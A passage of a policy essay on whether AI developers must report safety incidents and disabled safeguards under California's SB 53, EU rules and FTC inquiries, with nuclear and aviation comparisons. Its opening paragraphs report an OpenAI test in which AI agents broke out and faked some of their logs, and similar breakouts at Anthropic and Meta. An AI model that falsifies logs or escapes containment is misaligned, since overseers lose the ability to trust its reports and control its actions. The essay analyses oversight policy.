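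On the first condition, deception, Arnold and Llerena thought the models might simply have used every available means to solve the task, and nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether the models had hidden their efforts. METR's finding that the agents faked some of their logs makes deception much easier to establish. The second condition also seems to be met, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking and did not intend an attack on a real company. The third is the hardest to meet because, as Arnold and Llerena point out, the incident injured nobody and did limited financial damage, far short of mass casualties.

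The case that the incident was reportable is therefore stronger than it was in July, but a company's lawyers could still reasonably decide that it was not. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the incident fell outside the law, and says that similar breakouts at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either. OpenAI disclosed the incident itself and said it had been in touch with law enforcement.

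Even a mandatory report would have given the state little information. According to the statute's text, as published by Counsel Stack, the report must include only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The legislature also exempted these reports from California's public records law. Arnold and Llerena want regulators to ask when the developer noticed the problem, whether there were earlier signs, and how well the developer had secured the test. New York and Illinois define an incident the same way California does, so the gap exists there too.

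### Must anyone disclose a safeguard that was off?

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish any changes within 30 days. They must not lie about whether they comply, as AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* explains. If a developer promises a filter in its framework and the filter is off, it may be breaking the law even if nobody gets hurt. But it does not have to report the breach, and it can make a breach less likely by promising less.

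An early dispute shows how hard this is to enforce from outside. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with its GPT-5.3-Codex model, and OpenAI denied it. The attorney general's office would not tell Fortune (2026) whether it was investigating. State lawmakers later told Mission Local it was unclear whether AI companies were following the law.

Developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, though Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* notes that a developer may specify another reasonable schedule. A lapse would appear in the summary only if the developer knew about it and included it in the assessment.

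The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can ask operators directly about their safeguards. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency sought documents on safety incidents and safeguards, and Axios reported that it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC is relying on its existing power against unfair or deceptive practices, so an operator that advertises a safeguard while it is off could face FTC action. Companies have to answer these demands, but they have no general duty to report a lapse to the FTC unprompted. Bonta's investigation of OpenAI, opened by September 2026, also depends on an official suspecting something before asking.

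| Rule | What triggers a report | Does it cover a safeguard that was off without harm? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, incident reports | Harm, or deception by a model that raises catastrophic risk | No, unless the deception category applies |
| SB 53, risk summaries | Every three months or another agreed schedule | Only if the developer's assessment mentions it |
| EU rules for high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Serious incidents and known risks | Possibly, if the lapse creates a risk |
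| EU rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | Not clearly |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents, and changes that undermine the safety case | Possibly, to the regulator only |
| FTC inquiries | A demand from the agency | Only if the agency asks |

Anthropic's contractor gap is a good test of these rules. Nobody found any harm, no model had deceived the company, and the platforms were not a high-risk use. California's incident rule would not have applied. Anthropic published the gap mainly because it had chosen to publish risk reports, and a less open developer could probably have stayed silent.

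Nuclear regulation shows that a stricter rule is workable. American reactor operators must generally report to the regulator within 60 days if the plant was in a condition its licence prohibited, whether or not anything went wrong. A similar rule for AI would require a developer to say which safeguard was off, where, for how long and how it found out. Arnold and Llerena favour something close to this. They want reports on safety and security failures that reveal new information about a risk, even if no harm has occurred yet.

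### Cost, paperwork and fear of blame

The cost falls hardest on small companies. The European Commission estimates that complying with the AI Act costs €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems (Mills, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, 2026). For a firm with annual sales of €1 million, one such system would cost 2 to 4% of sales. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Act demands too much and that the amendment mostly provided more time. The amendment did simplify some obligations for smaller organisations, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*.

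Large companies can also use regulation to hold back rivals. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of models while developers train and test them. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this could protect OpenAI from newer competitors, but that such protections may be necessary. A year earlier, OpenAI had warned that young companies often cannot afford compliance costs.

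This is a good reason to put the heaviest duties on large developers, whose filters protect many deployers at once, but deployers should still have to report a lapse. An operator that already logs its filters could write a one-page notice with little effort, and a small deployer that uses the developer's filters would seldom have anything to report.

A more troubling objection is that companies will comply only on paper. Barkett and colleagues warn that new rules are unlikely to be enough by themselves. The Bhopal plant answered its audit with an action plan, but nobody with authority checked the valves. The remedy is for the regulator to accept only a test result, not a statement. An inspector could ask to send a harmful prompt through a route the inspector chooses and see whether the filter blocks it. The test would take an afternoon, and the operator could not prepare for it by writing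 a better policy.

Mandatory disclosure could also make companies more secretive. If a report can become evidence in a lawsuit, managers may prefer not to search for lapses. Arnold and Llerena see a related problem in the present voluntary system, where the companies that reveal most attract the most criticism. They suggest confidential reports, combined figures that do not identify a company, and more time to report incidents that need no emergency response. They also want minimum standards for risk assessments, so that a company cannot avoid reporting by looking less carefully.

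American aviation has a version of this bargain. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, unless they committed a crime or had an accident. AI regulators could likewise reduce the fine for an operator that quickly finds and reports its own lapse, and keep the full fine for one that hides it. Some of the information should still reach other developers. OpenAI's public disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own tests, which a confidential report to a state office would not have done.
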